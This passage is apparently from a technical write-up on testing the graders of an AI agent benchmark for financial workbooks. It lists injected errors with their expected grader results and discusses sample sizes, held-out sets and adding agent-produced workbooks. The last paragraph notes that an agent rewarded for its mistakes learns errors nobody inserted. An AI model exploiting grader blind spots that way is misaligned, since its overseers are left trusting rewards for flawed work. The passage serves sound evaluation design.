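| Costs of −9.0 and 11.9 in the same row | Sign error against the declaration |
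| Year 2 profit of −900 under "$ million" | Scale error |
| All amounts in thousands under "$ million" headings | Label error, or scale errors if the agent declared millions |
| Growth of −8.33 in a cell with a percent format | Label error |
| Payroll tax treated as income in both statements | Magnitude error in net cash |
| Instalment of $43,871.39 or $44,048.41 | Period error |

The expected result matters because a grader can reject a workbook for the wrong reason. If it rejects the profit of −900 only because it can't read the file's number format, the verdict is correct by chance, and the grader will also reject valid workbooks that use that format.

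A test in which the grader misses nothing is stronger evidence when it includes more examples. One caught error, as in the first MBABench, is compatible with almost any miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses fewer than 1% of sign errors, a designer needs about 300 independent examples with no misses. Three runs of a judge on the same workbook are not three independent examples. A program can produce hundreds of variants from a few dozen tasks, but variants of one task resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate tasks.

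The designer should also hold out part of the set while developing the grader and test the grader on that part only at the end. After training starts, the designer should add workbooks that the agent produced, because an agent that earns rewards for its mistakes will make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to insert.
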